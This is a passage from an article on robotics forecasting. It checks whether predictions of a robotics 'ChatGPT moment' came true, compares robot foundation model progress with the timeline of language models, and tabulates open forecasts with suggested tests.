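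Robot developers have an advantage because they can build on existing language models. In 2019 OpenAI had no better model from which GPT-2 could learn about the world. VLAs and Astra start with much of this knowledge of the world, so their developers don't have to repeat every stage between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. They may be able to skip most of the work on following instructions and concentrate on physical skill, which had no equivalent stage in the development of language models.

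### A forecast that runs out in December 2026

On 12 June 2025, Bayley Wang wrote that robotics was "one generation and perhaps 18 months away from a ChatGPT moment", when robots would start to solve real-world problems better than people can. The 18 months end on 12 December 2026.

With a week to go, Wang's forecast has failed by its own standard. Robots that run on foundation models are mostly slower than people and make more mistakes, even at jobs they were trained to do. Amazon's Vulcan and Waymo's cars compete with people, but they are specialised machines, and both were in use before Wang made the forecast. No general-purpose robot has come close to ChatGPT's popularity.

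A later article in the same series, PrismaX's *The Gr00t Article Series Part 4*, sets a lower bar for a GPT-3 era. It requires that ordinary users can do something compelling with a robot model and that the model is robust enough for real applications. S1 and GEN-1.5 partly meet the first condition, since users can show a robot a task without programming, but they don't meet the second because their success rates on new tasks are far too low.

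Wang's forecast was right about the direction. GR00T 2, announced 17 months later, uses human video to make fine-tuning much less of an obstacle.

Wang's timing was too optimistic even if robotics had kept pace with language models, because it in effect had robots getting from GPT-2 to ChatGPT in less than half the time language models took. GPT-3 came 15 months after GPT-2, and ChatGPT came 45 months after it. If GR00T's release in March 2025 corresponded to GPT-2's, the same intervals would put a robot GPT-3 in June 2026 and a robot ChatGPT in December 2028. The one-shot results came in August 2026, only two months after the GPT-3 date.

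### Forecasts still open

Unitree's Wang Xingxing, who has high hopes for GPT-7, expects a breakthrough "within one or two years", according to TechRadar's *Robots could get a ‘ChatGPT moment’* (13 October 2026). Unitree mostly sells robot bodies, so it would profit if another company's model made them useful.

SEP reports forecasts that three researchers made around 2025, along with the engineer's own. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, thinks autonomous generalist robots could realistically be in wide use in less than ten years. Fei-Fei Li, whose company World Labs develops world models, guesses that they will be good enough for large-scale robot learning in five years. Yann LeCun expects AI that understands the physical world in three to five years.

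For each forecast that can be tested, the table gives the latest date consistent with it and a result that would support it. The supporting results are suggested tests, since few of the forecasters gave their own. The table also includes Jia Peng's estimate of three to five years.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Latest date | What would show it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Xingxing | A breakthrough in robot intelligence | October 2028 | One model finishes at least 90% of varied household jobs in unfamiliar homes, with no training for each job |
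| SEP's engineer | Robot models nearly as accessible to developers as language models | About 2030 | A programmer with no robotics training gets a robot to do a new job reliably within a day |
| Fei-Fei Li | World models that enable large-scale robot learning | About 2030 | Leading robots get most of their practice inside world models, and the skills work on real robots |
| Jia Peng | Robots as productive as Claude Code | 2031 | Customers renew contracts for general-purpose robots because the work is worth more than it costs |
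| Sergey Levine | Wide use of autonomous generalist robots | 2034 | Hundreds of thousands of robots each do several kinds of paid work with little remote help |
| Paritosh Mohan | A robot that can move between a warehouse, a kitchen and a building site with minimal retraining | About 2035 | The same robot and model do paid work in all three |

If the result hasn't happened by the date in the table, the forecast was wrong, or at least too early. Mohan's forecast would also be wrong if such a robot appeared by 2030. LeCun's forecast is not in the table because people could argue indefinitely about whether a model understands the physical world.

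Wang Xingxing's forecast is the boldest and will be settled first. General models have improved fast enough that it could come true, but most of their progress has been in deciding what to do. They are still weak at fitting parts together and reacting quickly, and a test in real homes would expose both weaknesses. If the one-shot results of August 2026 correspond to GPT-3, and robots follow the same timetable as language models, the robot equivalent of ChatGPT would arrive in early 2029, a few months after Wang Xingxing's deadline. That is a reasonable guess for when ordinary people will be able to teach a robot a simple job and rely on it. Levine's forecast of wide use should have a later date, because wide use also depends on factories, prices and years of safe operation.

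Mohan describes a more demanding test for a factory robot. The robot would watch an experienced worker for a couple of shifts and ask a few questions, such as whether fragile goods need special handling. By the third day, it would be doing the heavy physical work.
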